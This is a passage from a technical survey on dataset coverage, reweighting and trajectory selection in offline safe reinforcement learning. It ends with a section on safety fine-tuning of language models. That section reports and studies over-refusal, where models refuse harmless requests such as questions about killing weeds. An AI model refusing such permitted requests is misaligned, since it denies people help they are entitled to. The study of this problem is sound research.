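| 10 | 77% careful, 23% speeding | 76 | 23 | 3.1 |
| 30 | All speeding | 95 | 100 | 4 |

For a threshold of 4, the careful log is about four times as efficient as the even dataset. It becomes much worse as the threshold moves away from the drivers' usual behaviour, and it can't support a threshold of 2 because nobody in it stays parked. The even dataset's $C^*$ never exceeds 4, but a quarter of its data comes from the drive that gets lost and clips the kerbs, which is not part of the best policy at any threshold. Leaving that drive out and dividing the data equally among the other three lowers the worst $C^*$ to 3. In theory, then, a pessimistic learner that must serve many thresholds needs data spread along the frontier and gains little from data below it.

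A learner may also be able to combine parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. One driver might be careful in the first half of a journey and reckless in the second, and another might do the reverse. Both drives fall in the middle of the plane, but together they contain all the actions of a careful drive. The data can therefore contain the actions needed to reach a region of the plane even if no trajectory falls there.

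### A benchmark built to cover the plane

The clearest example of data designed to cover the tradeoff space is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. They trained policies on most of its tasks with seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gradually raising or lowering the cost threshold during training so that the policies made different tradeoffs. They kept the policies' actions fairly random to add variety. For the driving tasks, they varied how aggressively a rule-based driver behaved. They then merged the trajectories and applied a *density filter* to remove some from crowded parts of the cost-reward plane.

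The resulting dataset has over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks. Of these tasks, 21 are in SafetyGymnasium, where simulated robots move among hazards or run under a speed limit, eight are shorter tasks in BulletSafetyGym, and nine are in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The filter can only remove trajectories from crowded regions, so it makes the data more even across the combinations of reward and cost that the policies reached, but adds no data for combinations they never reached.

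A dataset can also cover outcomes evenly without covering levels of skill evenly. In the speed-limit tasks, chance has little influence, and higher rewards generally come with higher costs. In tasks where a robot must reach a goal or press buttons, the starting layout is random. A lucky layout can give the robot a direct path to the goal, so a high reward at low cost may be weak evidence of a skilled policy.

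### Three ways to learn from the same data

Liu and colleagues' simplest baseline is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. They trained it on all the data and, separately, on only the trajectories that met the cost limit. They also tested the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced CDT to avoid retraining for every new cost limit, which most earlier methods required. CDT learns to predict the next action from the recent past and two numbers, the reward and cost still to come in that trajectory. In use, the operator sets both numbers at the start, and the program subtracts the actual reward and cost after each step.

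Scores in the table are averages over each group of tasks. A reward of 0 is the lowest recorded for a task and 1 the highest. Cost is a multiple of the threshold, so anything above 1 exceeds it.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium: reward, cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 | 7 of 38 |
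| Cloning safe data | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 of 38 |

Cloning the whole dataset produces a high-cost policy largely because of how the dataset was built. The cost thresholds range from 10 to 80, while the highest recorded costs range from 40 to 400 depending on the task, so data spread over the cost-reward plane include many trajectories far above the limit. A policy that copies all of them has roughly their average cost. Uniform coverage can therefore help a learner that compares outcomes but harm one that only imitates. Cloning only the safe trajectories removes most of the excess cost but earns less reward.

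CDT got more reward than safe cloning in all three groups, and on average its cost was close to the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a theory of when such a model can deliver the reward and cost that an operator asks for. Let $\alpha$ be the probability, from the least favourable starting situation, that the recorded behaviour produces exactly the requested pair. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a step turns out differently from usual. With unlimited data, the mismatch is at most a constant times

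$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2 .$$

The rarer the requested outcome, the more of its examples may be due to luck, which the policy can't reproduce by copying the actions. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the expression is 0.12 for an outcome with probability 0.1 and 10 for one with probability 0.001. (For cost, the theorem as stated limits only how far the result falls below the target, but the same argument should also limit how far it rises above.) The larger value for rare outcomes is a reason to cover the plane itself evenly. If an operator may request any of $K$ attainable outcomes, the smallest $\alpha$ is as large as possible when each outcome has a share of $1/K$.

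The benchmark results fit the part of the theory about chance. CDT met the limit on all five speed-limit tasks and broke it on all eight goal and button tasks in SafetyGymnasium.

### What the density experiments tested

Liu and colleagues did not compare their filtered datasets with unfiltered ones, so DSRL provides no direct evidence that thinning the crowded regions improved safety. The comparison would be hard to make afterwards, because they also filtered during collection to save memory.

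In an experiment that varied the amount of data, most algorithms had lower costs with more trajectories. CDT changed little, while two value-based methods were much more sensitive. But the experiment changed the dataset's size and density together, so it can't separate the benefit of an even spread from the benefit of more examples.

Another experiment, more informative about coverage, removed trajectories from particular regions. Removing the higher-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the plane left a "tempting" dataset in which high rewards came mostly with high costs. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, policies trained on this dataset usually had high reward and high cost. Removing the higher-reward trajectories from the high-cost half instead tended to make the policies safer. The low-cost part of the frontier therefore seems to matter most for learning a policy that is both safe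 and useful, as the coverage theory suggests.

### Learning from the whole region below the limit

Newer methods need less data at exactly the requested cost. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that CDT is wrong to treat cost like reward. An operator who sets a threshold of 10 wants a cost of at most 10, but CDT has learned to imitate trajectories with a cost of about 10, and the data may contain few of them.

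The B2R method keeps every trajectory whose total cost is within the limit and changes its cost labels. If the limit is 10, a drive with a total cost of 4 gets 6 added to its remaining cost at every step, so the remaining cost starts at 10 and ends at 6. The actions stay the same. Every safe drive then becomes an example of what to do under a limit of 10, so the dataset no longer needs many drives right at the limit.

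Su and colleagues illustrate the advantage of including data from below a safety limit with a vehicle that is rewarded for going faster but has a speed limit of 10. A policy trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and breaking the limit. When the data also included slower drives, the policy held a steady speed somewhat below the limit. Examples at a boundary help locate it efficiently, but they can be poor examples to imitate because a small error is enough to cross it.

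*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents RCDT, which keeps CDT's two targets but also penalizes estimated cost, uses estimated values for guidance, and gives more weight to safe, high-reward trajectories. For each task, one trained RCDT policy serves all three thresholds. B2R selects and relabels its data for a particular threshold, although Su and colleagues also describe a preliminary version for several thresholds.

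| Method | SafetyGymnasium: reward, cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2R | 0.42, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.62 | 35 of 38 |
| RCDT | 0.59, 0.95 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.69, 0.71 | 29 of 34 |

The RCDT results omit the four button tasks, and CDT had exceeded the limit by more than half on all four, so the SafetyGymnasium averages aren't directly comparable. Both methods failed on the same three circle-following tasks. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to the data, because the high-reward trajectories contain high-cost actions and there are too few examples of the precise control needed to keep a robot just inside the boundary. Relabelling can't add those missing actions to the dataset.

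### How well do these methods follow a new threshold?

The standard DSRL score is a weak test of whether a policy adapts to the cost threshold, because it divides cost by the threshold and averages the result over three thresholds. A policy that ignores the threshold and always has a cost of 30 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at thresholds of 20, 40 and 80. Its average of 0.875 is below 1 and so counts as safe, even though the policy exceeds the strictest threshold by 50%.

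Plots of cost against the requested threshold are more revealing. In *GAS* (2026), CDT broke tight limits and was too cautious at loose ones, while the new method kept to the limits across the range tested. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports better control than CDT, and attributes it to a training signal that relies less on the noisy record of remaining cost. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CAPS, which trains several policies with different tradeoffs and switches between them. All of these designs still need data along the frontier, because a request for high reward at very low cost fails if the data contain no actions that achieve it.

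Stricter thresholds also make much of an evenly spread dataset irrelevant. If trajectories had costs spread evenly from 0 to 200, 40% of them would meet a threshold of 80 but only 5% would meet a threshold of 10. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses thresholds of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other two groups.

### From an even benchmark to an uneven log

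Real logs rarely look like DSRL. A company's drivers follow one set of rules and aren't trained to drive at different levels of recklessness, so most of their journeys land in a small part of the plane. DSRL includes, by design, the variety that a policy for many thresholds needs. Good scores on it show that a method can use this variety, but they are weaker evidence of how well the method works on data that lacks it.

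*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* provides a partial test on the five speed-limit tasks. Some reduced datasets kept only the trajectories with the lowest rewards, down to the bottom 60%, and others kept only the top and bottom of the reward ranking, down to 10% at each end. RCDT stayed within the cost limit in all 30 combinations of task and reduced dataset, and CDT in 28. But safety margins shrank with only the top and bottom 10%: RCDT's average cost rose from 0.24 to 0.63 of the limit, while its average reward fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. Chance also matters little in these tasks, and half of the trajectories in the top-and-bottom datasets were among the best available. A log with a handful of good trajectories among thousands of mediocre ones would be a harder test.

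Results from benchmarks that imitate real logs are less encouraging, although these benchmarks measure reward without a cost limit. *NeoRL* (2021) collected its data with cautious policies like those a company might run. All but one of the offline methods it tested failed to beat either simple cloning or the policy that had produced the data. Its successor, NeoRL2, uses tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with limited data and coverage. Newer methods do better on NeoRL2. The method in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) had the highest total score and led on four of the seven datasets. Rankings on DSRL therefore may not carry over to such data, and a benchmark with both realistic logs and cost limits would be more informative.

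A narrow log can still be the better dataset for a narrow purpose. If its drivers already meet the required threshold and drive well, single-policy coverage is nearly perfect, and a pessimistic learner or even plain cloning may be enough. The log becomes inadequate when the operator wants a much better policy or a different threshold. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and refusing to deploy a new policy where coverage is poor. This check matters because testing on the log may not reveal the problem. In *NeoRL*'s experiments, methods for evaluating policies from recorded data were hardly better than random choice at picking a good policy.

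## Does rebalancing the data make offline reinforcement learning safer?

A log with few examples of the behaviour an operator wants may still be useful if the developer rebalances it before training by resampling, weighting or discarding trajectories. Researchers first did this to increase reward, without any safety constraint. Adding a safety constraint changes which data to favour, because the trajectories with the highest reward are often the most dangerous.

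### Why cautious learners copy the majority

Many offline methods penalize a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, which keeps it away from actions whose value they can't estimate. The penalty usually counts every recorded step equally, so it pulls the policy towards the most common behaviour in the data. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning via Data Rebalancing* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, adapted here to a road junction. Suppose the recorded drivers went straight 80% of the time, turned left 20% of the time and never turned right. If turning left is by far the best choice, the penalty correctly discourages turning right, but it also pushes the policy towards going straight.

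Resampling can correct an imbalance in the data without encouraging untried actions. If a dataset contains no right turns, for example, a developer can raise the share of left turns from 20% to 80%, but right turns stay at zero under any weighting.

### Weighting by reward

Yue and colleagues draw step $i$ of the dataset with probability

$$P_i=\frac{p_i^{\,a}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,a}},\qquad p_i=\frac{R_i-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}+p_{\text{base}},$$

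where $R_i$ is the total reward of the trajectory that contains the step. With $a=0$ the log keeps its proportions, and as $a$ grows the best trajectory takes over. The constant $p_{\text{base}}$ keeps the worst trajectories from disappearing altogether. With $a=1$ and $p_{\text{base}}=0$, the rule raised the total score of four offline methods on nine simulated running tasks by 5% to 13%. For implicit Q-learning, one of the strongest methods at the time, the total rose from 682.7 to 726.2. Almost all of that gain came from the six datasets that mixed good and bad policies. On the three datasets from a single mediocre policy, the total went from 191.8 to 192.2.

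Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, derive a similar rule from an explicit goal. They choose trajectory weights $w_i$ that sum to 1 and maximize

$$\sum_i w_i R_i-\eta\sum_i w_i\log w_i .$$

The first sum is the average reward of the reweighted data. Maximizing it alone would put all the weight on the single best trajectory. The second term is $\eta$ times the entropy of the weights, the measure of evenness that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use for coverage. The solution is $w_i\propto e^{R_i/\eta}$, so a large $\eta$ leaves the logged data almost unchanged and a small $\eta$ concentrates the weight on the best trajectories.

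This rule can favour trajectories with lucky starting positions, so Hong and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts the average reward expected from each starting point. They then worked out when weighting can help. If a share $p$ of the trajectories comes from experts who always score 1 and the rest from novices who always score 0, the spread of rewards above the average is $p(1-p)^2$. This spread is largest when a third of the data comes from experts and zero when all of it does. Where the spread was very low, no sampling strategy improved the results.

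Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) later weighted individual steps in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*. Their method, density-ratio weighting, trains a network to find weights $w(s,a)$ that maximize the average of $w(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. The weights must also be consistent with some policy's behaviour. A policy can't often reach a situation unless it often takes actions that lead there, so the method penalizes weights that break this balance. Another penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on a few rare steps.

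They tested density-ratio weighting on 72 imbalanced datasets, most of them mixtures in which 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the trajectories came from a competent policy and the rest from a random one. Trajectories began in similar positions in 32 datasets and in varied positions in another 32. The other eight datasets were 20 times smaller. Density-ratio weighting did better than sampling in the log's own proportions in all three groups. Where starting positions were similar, it beat trajectory weighting only when the two were combined. Where they varied, it beat every alternative, probably because a trajectory's total reward depends so much on where it starts. In the small datasets, no method could outperform a random policy when only 1% or 5% of the trajectories were competent, so the published small-dataset tests use 10%.

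The "uniform sampling" in that title means drawing every recorded step with equal probability, which reproduces the log's proportions rather than covering the space uniformly. None of these methods is designed to produce either of the two datasets described at the start. They shift the data towards the distribution of a better policy, which may occupy a small part of the space and occur rarely in the log. That agrees with the theory of single-policy coverage, but the weights add no information about the better policy. They help because they stop the penalty from pulling the learner towards the majority of the data.

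### When high reward means high cost

The four drives across town show what goes wrong when safety matters. The dataset has equal numbers of each drive before weighting, and the table shows the average reward and cost of a policy that repeats whole drives in the weighted proportions. The reward-only row uses Yue and colleagues' rule, and the threshold is 10.

| Weighting | Parked | Careful | Speeding | Lost | Reward | Cost |
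|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 51 | 14.8 |
| By reward | 0% | 34% | 46% | 20% | 76 | 20.1 |
| Only drives within the threshold | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 35 | 2 |
| Best policy for this threshold | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0% | 76 | 10 |

Weighting by reward gets as much reward as the best policy but at twice the cost. Discarding every drive above the threshold makes the policy safe, but the car then stays parked in half of the policy's drives. Discarding those drives also removes the speeding drives that the best policy would include.

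In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) found the same danger on 15 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. Policies trained to copy all the data exceeded the cost threshold on 13 of the tasks, while those trained to copy only the highest-reward trajectories exceeded it on all 15.

### Tempting and conservative datasets

The type of data determines the direction of the error. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) compares each recorded policy with the best policy that meets the cost threshold. A *tempting* policy has a higher average reward than that policy, so it must exceed the threshold. A *conservative* policy has a lower reward and a lower cost. A dataset takes the label of the policy that produced it, and a real log can mix the two types.

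They also bound how much harm a mismatch can do. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that meets the threshold and $\pi$ the learned one. Let $d^*$ and $d^D$ be the distributions of situations under $\pi^*$ and in the data. Then

$$|V_c(\pi)-V_c(\pi^*)|\le\frac{2c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(D(d^D,d^*)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big)\Big).$$

Here $V_c$ is the average total cost, with each later step discounted by another factor of $\gamma$, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, and $D$ is total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The first term in the brackets accounts for meeting different situations, and the second for acting differently in the same ones. The proof assumes that the situations the learned policy meets lie between those in the data and those the best policy meets.

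The bound is loose. If a step can cost at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a mismatch of 0.1 in the situations allows a cost difference of 20, which is the whole threshold in Yao and colleagues' main tests. The bound also doesn't distinguish costs that are too high from costs that are too low. A conservative dataset can be just as far from the best policy as a tempting one, but a learner that stays close to the conservative data will miss out on reward instead of causing harm.

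The obvious remedy is to weight the trajectories by both reward and cost so that the data resemble the best policy's behaviour. Yao and colleagues tried this on a dataset that covered the cost-reward plane and on a tempting dataset with few safe trajectories. Weighting worked on the first but not on the second, which lacked the examples that weighting needed to emphasize. This is the most direct evidence here for collecting data across the tradeoff space. Broad coverage lets a developer choose the best training distribution for a single threshold later, although it isn't that distribution itself.

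### Generating the missing trajectories

For logs without such coverage, Yao and colleagues generate new data with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples step by step. Given a target reward and a target cost, which the developer sets from the threshold, their model generates short sequences of situations. Other models trained on the same log then fill in the action that would lead from each situation to the next, along with its reward and cost. They aim to combine parts of mediocre trajectories into sequences that are both safe and useful.

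They tested the method on tempting datasets for six tasks in which simulated robots run or circle. The learner was BCQ-Lag, which estimates reward and cost, keeps its actions close to those in the data, and raises a penalty when cost exceeds the threshold. Both columns of the table use this learner, so the difference between them shows the effect of the generated data. Costs are given as multiples of the threshold.

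| Task | Original data: reward, cost | Generated data: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, running | 0.51, 1.96 | 0.28, 0.79 |
| Car, running | 0.96, 2.31 | 0.85, 0.02 |
| Drone, running | 0.76, 5.19 | 0.13, 0.79 |
| Ball, circling | 0.76, 2.62 | 0.70, 0.45 |
| Car, circling | 0.79, 3.25 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| Drone, circling | 0.88, 3.90 | 0.60, 0.25 |

The average cost fell from 3.2 times the threshold to about half of it, while the average reward fell from 0.78 to 0.55. No other method in the comparison was safe on all six tasks. With data from a simpler generator, whose output largely didn't match its instructions, BCQ-Lag was safe on only one task. On the ball-circling task, generated data amounting to under 2% of the size of the original dataset was enough to learn a good policy.

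The running drone met the threshold mostly by achieving very little. The circling car's cost of 0.89 averages three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so an individual run could easily be unsafe. The method is also somewhat circular. Yao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy can exceed the threshold, but they assume that the generator is accurate in the situations the best policy would meet. A tempting dataset covers those situations worst, and the cost labels there come from a model trained on the same thin data.

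### Selecting whole trajectories with 200 labels

Both of these remedies need a cost for every recorded step. Haroon and Fleming's method is designed for data without these costs. It uses 1,000 pairs of short clips, labeled only with which clip is safer, and 200 trajectories, labeled with whether the total cost exceeded the threshold.

The comparisons train a network to give each situation a safety value $V(s)$. The network's probability that clip A is safer than clip B is

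$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}},$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the sums of the values over each clip. A trajectory's score is its average value. The method keeps the trajectories with the highest scores and trains a policy to copy them.

The method uses the 200 labels to decide how many trajectories to keep. It first tests whether at most a quarter of the top 15% are unsafe. If that selection passes, the method tests a slightly larger one, and so on until a selection fails or the method has kept 70%. About 30 of the 200 labels fall in the top 15%. If exactly a quarter of the trajectories in that selection were unsafe, four or fewer of the 30 labeled ones would be unsafe just under 10% of the time, so the test at a 10% error level allows four. A selection that is 10% unsafe passes about 82% of the time, and one that is 20% unsafe passes only about 25% of the time.

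The method certifies the largest selection that passed before the first failure. The probability that it certifies a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe is at most 10%. If the top 15% fails, it certifies nothing and instead uses a cautious estimate of how much of the data is safe.

The selection method's policies were safe on 12 of the 15 DSRL tasks, with thresholds of 20 or 25. Copying all the truly safe trajectories also produced safe policies on 12 tasks, but it requires a label for every trajectory. The selection method certified its selection on only four tasks, so most of its 12 safe policies came from uncertified selections. Methods that use the cost of every step did much worse at these strict thresholds. CDT was safe on five tasks, and two methods that estimate values or correct the data distribution were safe on four and two. With the same settings, the selection method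 was also safe on all five tasks tested from another simulator.

A simpler method, a classifier trained on 200 yes-or-no labels and no comparisons, came close, producing safe policies on 11 of the 15 tasks. The main advantage of the comparisons seems to be that they leave the labels free for an independent check. Haroon and Fleming generated all the comparisons and labels from the benchmark's own costs, so apart from tests with simulated errors, the results don't show how well the method works with human judges.

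### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate applies to the training set, not the policy. The table shows six of the tasks. The method issued certificates for the half-cheetah and the first point-robot goal task.

| Task and threshold | Cloning all data: reward, cost | Cloning truly safe data: reward, cost | Haroon and Fleming's selection: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, speed limit, 20 | 2,596, 106 | 2,170, 3 | 2,124, 3 |
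| Ant, speed limit, 20 | 2,876, 175 | 2,871, 6 | 2,499, 1 |
| Swimmer, speed limit, 20 | 120, 92 | 119, 37 | 116, 59 |
| Point robot, goal 1, 25 | 17.5, 36.9 | 10.4, 12.6 | 7.2, 8.7 |
| Point robot, goal 2, 25 | 15.0, 76.6 | 7.1, 21.4 | 6.2, 20.8 |
| Point robot, button 1, 25 | 7.5, 50.9 | 1.6, 19.9 | −0.1, 14.3 |

The swimmer is the clearest example of mostly safe data producing an unsafe policy. Only 14.5% of its selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was almost three times the threshold. Even data with no unsafe trajectories produced an unsafe swimmer. Small copying errors can take a policy over the threshold, as in Su and colleagues' speed-limit example. Data that counts as unsafe can also produce a safe policy, because a trajectory with a cost of 26 is classed as unsafe when the threshold is 25.

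Safety reduced reward much more on some tasks than on others. Compared with cloning everything, the selection lost 18% of the reward on the half-cheetah task and 13% on the ant task. It lost more than half on both of the point robot's goal tasks and all of it on the robot's button task. Some loss was unavoidable because part of that reward came from crossing hazards, but cloning the truly safe data kept noticeably more of the reward on the first goal task.

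The 10% error rate limits how often the method issues a wrong certificate across all random draws of the 200 labels, including draws that lead to no certificate, so more than 10% of the certificates it issues can be wrong. On the ant task, it issued a certificate in under 1% of draws, and every one was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting each certificate together with how often the task would be certified.

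A developer who can run the policy can test it directly. Across all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming put the probability that an episode exceeds its threshold at 22% for their selection, 24% for cloning the truly safe data and 63% for cloning everything. Many episodes therefore exceed the threshold even when the average is under it. The advantage of certifying the data is that a developer can do it before any policy exists.

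### Weighting steps or weighting trajectories?

Haroon and Fleming selected whole trajectories after finding that weights on individual steps could fail even with perfect information. They had multiplied the loss on each recorded action by a weight that grew with the improvement in safety value that followed it. In one version, they replaced the learned safety values with the exact cost of each step. The resulting policies had an average cost of 235 ± 192 on the half-cheetah task and 169 on the ant task, against a threshold of 20. They were safe on only two of the nine tasks. Weights based on exact future costs did no better.

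They also proved that the problem can be unavoidable. Imagine a corridor with a safe and a risky action at every step and a threshold of zero. One driver in five always chooses the safe action, and the others choose it 70% of the time, independently at each step. Safe actions then make up 76% of the data at every step. A policy that sees only its current position can't tell which kind of driver it is copying. If safe actions get $W$ times the weight of risky ones, the policy chooses the safe action with probability

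$$\frac{0.76\,W}{0.76\,W+0.24}.$$

With $W=20$, the chance of a safe action at each step is 98.4%, which gives only a 21% chance of completing 100 steps safely and about one chance in six million of completing 1,000. A 99% chance over 1,000 steps would require a weight of about 31,000. Keeping only the trajectories with no risky actions solves the problem, because every action left in the data is safe.

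Weighting individual steps is less of a problem in real tasks than in the corridor, because the current situation usually reveals something about what came before. When Haroon and Fleming used their learned safety values in the same step-by-step weights, the policies were safe on seven of the nine tasks, compared with eight for whole-trajectory selection. The learned values did better than exact costs because they fall gradually as a violation approaches, whereas a step's cost is zero until the violation happens. The case against weighting steps therefore looks fairly weak if we count only the number of safe tasks.

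The rewards strengthen that case, but only for some tasks. With step weights, the half-cheetah earned 544 and the swimmer 15, compared with 2,124 and 116 after whole-trajectory selection. On the first point-robot goal task, however, policies trained with step weights earned almost twice as much as those trained with selection and stayed just under the threshold. Selection seems more reliable when safety depends on a long sequence of careful actions, and cutting up the sequence can destroy that advantage. Policies that copied only the truly safe segments of trajectories were safe on just two of the 15 tasks.

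### Soft weights for reward and cost

Selection treats a trajectory just above the threshold as harshly as a disastrous one. RCDT, the method in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead gives every trajectory a weight that changes smoothly with its total reward and cost:

$$W(\tau)=e^{\,aR(\tau)}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-g\,(c_{\lim}-C(\tau))}} .$$

The first factor is the reward weighting from earlier. The second is close to 1 when the cost is well below a reference level $c_{\lim}$, one half at that level, and close to 0 far above it. In the driving example, with $c_{\lim}=10$, $g=0.5$, $a=2$ and rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two safe drives would get 19% and 81% of the weight, and the two unsafe ones practically nothing. The policy's average reward would be 56, compared with 35 for keeping all safe drives equally, and its cost would be 3.2.

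RCDT's developers removed the weights, the value estimates and the cost penalty one at a time on three speed-limit tasks to measure how much each contributes. Costs are again given as multiples of the threshold.

| Task | CDT: reward, cost | RCDT without weights: reward, cost | Full RCDT: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.63, 0.30 | 0.67, 0.76 | 0.68, 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.61, 0.22 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.45 |
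| Walker | 0.79, 0.03 | 0.79, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.01 |

Adding the weights reduced the cost by about 40% on the first two tasks with no loss of reward. Removing the cost penalty instead raised the cost from 0.46 to 0.82 for the swimmer and from 0.45 to 0.54 for the hopper, so the weights did more than the penalty on the hopper task. But every version in the table was within the threshold, with or without the weights, and none used the weights alone. Plain CDT had the lowest cost on two of the three tasks. The experiment shows that weighting can offset the extra risk from seeking higher reward, but not that it can make an unsafe policy safe.

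### When should a developer discard unsafe data?

Discarding unsafe trajectories usually makes cloning safer, as it did for the DSRL baselines. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, it raised the number of safe tasks from two to 12. It didn't help on two tasks where even cloning only the truly safe trajectories produced policies with costs of 33 and 44, well above the threshold of 25. Discarding too much can also hurt. For the swimmer, keeping more trajectories lowered the cost from 59 to 15, although the results varied widely between training runs.

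A cloned policy can be safe even if the selection includes some unsafe trajectories, because safe examples outnumber unsafe ones in most situations. A method conditioned on high reward needs a cleaner selection, because it favors the unsafe trajectories that remain. Haroon and Fleming tested cloning and CDT, a method of the second kind, on the same data. When they allowed up to 40% of the selection to be unsafe, cloned policies were safe on 22 of 24 selections, but CDT exceeded the threshold on at least one selection for every navigation task. When they lowered the limit to 25%, CDT was safe in all 36 runs, including on two navigation tasks where it had exceeded the threshold by almost half when trained on all the data.

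Methods that estimate the value or cost of actions sometimes need bad examples for contrast. Yue and colleagues have the clearest evidence, though it concerns reward rather than cost. In their maze tasks, a trajectory scores 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Removing every failure cut the total score of implicit Q-learning from 367 to 242, probably because the remaining trajectories all had the same outcome, so the method could no longer distinguish good positions from bad ones. Keeping the failures but sampling successes six times as often restored the total to 368, although the score in one of the large mazes stayed far below its original level. The best result, 409, came from training first on the data in its original proportions and then fine-tuning part of the network on the rebalanced data.

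The same reasoning suggests that a cost estimator trained only on safe drives would have little basis for predicting the cost of speeding. That matters less if the learner stays close to its data and never evaluates speeding. BCQ-Lag, which estimates costs, became much safer when Yao and colleagues trained it on generated low-cost data. None of these studies removed the unsafe trajectories from a cost estimator's training data while leaving everything else unchanged, so it is uncertain how much such an estimator depends on them.

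RCDT avoids the choice by applying its weights only to the part of the loss that trains the policy to imitate recorded actions. Its reward and cost estimators learn from trajectories drawn without those weights. A speeding drive therefore contributes almost nothing to what the policy copies, but the cost estimator still learns from it that speeding has a high cost.

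## What mix of harmful and harmless examples works in language-model fine-tuning?

A driving system that learns by copying recorded drives will drive recklessly if the recorded drives are reckless. Harmful requests are less of a problem for a language model that learns by copying, because the developer can pair each one with a refusal. But the model may then also refuse harmless requests that look similar. A developer can try to prevent this by changing the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, choosing harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones, or improving the answers. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the ratio matters least.

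### Why models judge requests by their wording

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to the desired reply. For a request $x$ and a reply made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the next token, given the request and the reply so far. Most refusals open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", so the model mainly has to learn when to start a reply that way. This takes few examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a dataset with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic requests.

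The same loss leads to over-refusal. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, given the features of the request that the model uses. Suppose a model uses only whether a request contains the word "kill", which appears in 200 of 2,000 harmful requests and 10 of 20,000 general instructions. The model will then refuse requests containing the word with a probability of 200/210, or 95%. Doubling the general instructions lowers this to 91%, while adding just 200 harmless requests about killing weeds, time or computer processes lowers it to 49%. The word alone is then a poor guide, so the model can reduce its loss much further only by using the rest of the request.

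Xue and colleagues found signs of this kind of learning inside a real model. They removed the harmful part from each of its harmful training requests, then compared the model's internal representations of these cleaned-up requests with those of harmless test requests. The test requests that the model refused were closer to the cleaned-up requests than the ones it answered were. Moving a request further away also reduced refusals. A model that refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests refused only 45% after a rewrite that could drop any of their details.

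### Early evidence on the number of safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. Without any safety examples, the smaller Llama model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the data, made the models much less harmful.

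With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training data, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. Such benchmarks contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model can refuse nearly all of them and still score well.

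Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few examples like these test prompts. Their experiment couldn't confirm it, because the number of harmful examples and their share of the data rose together.

### Varying the share of safety data

Later experiments varied the mix more deliberately, but their results don't point to a single best one. Fine-tuning a model for a specific task can weaken the refusals it has already learned, even if the task is harmless. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on school maths problems, with different proportions of safety examples mixed in. Improvements in safety generally came with more over-refusal.

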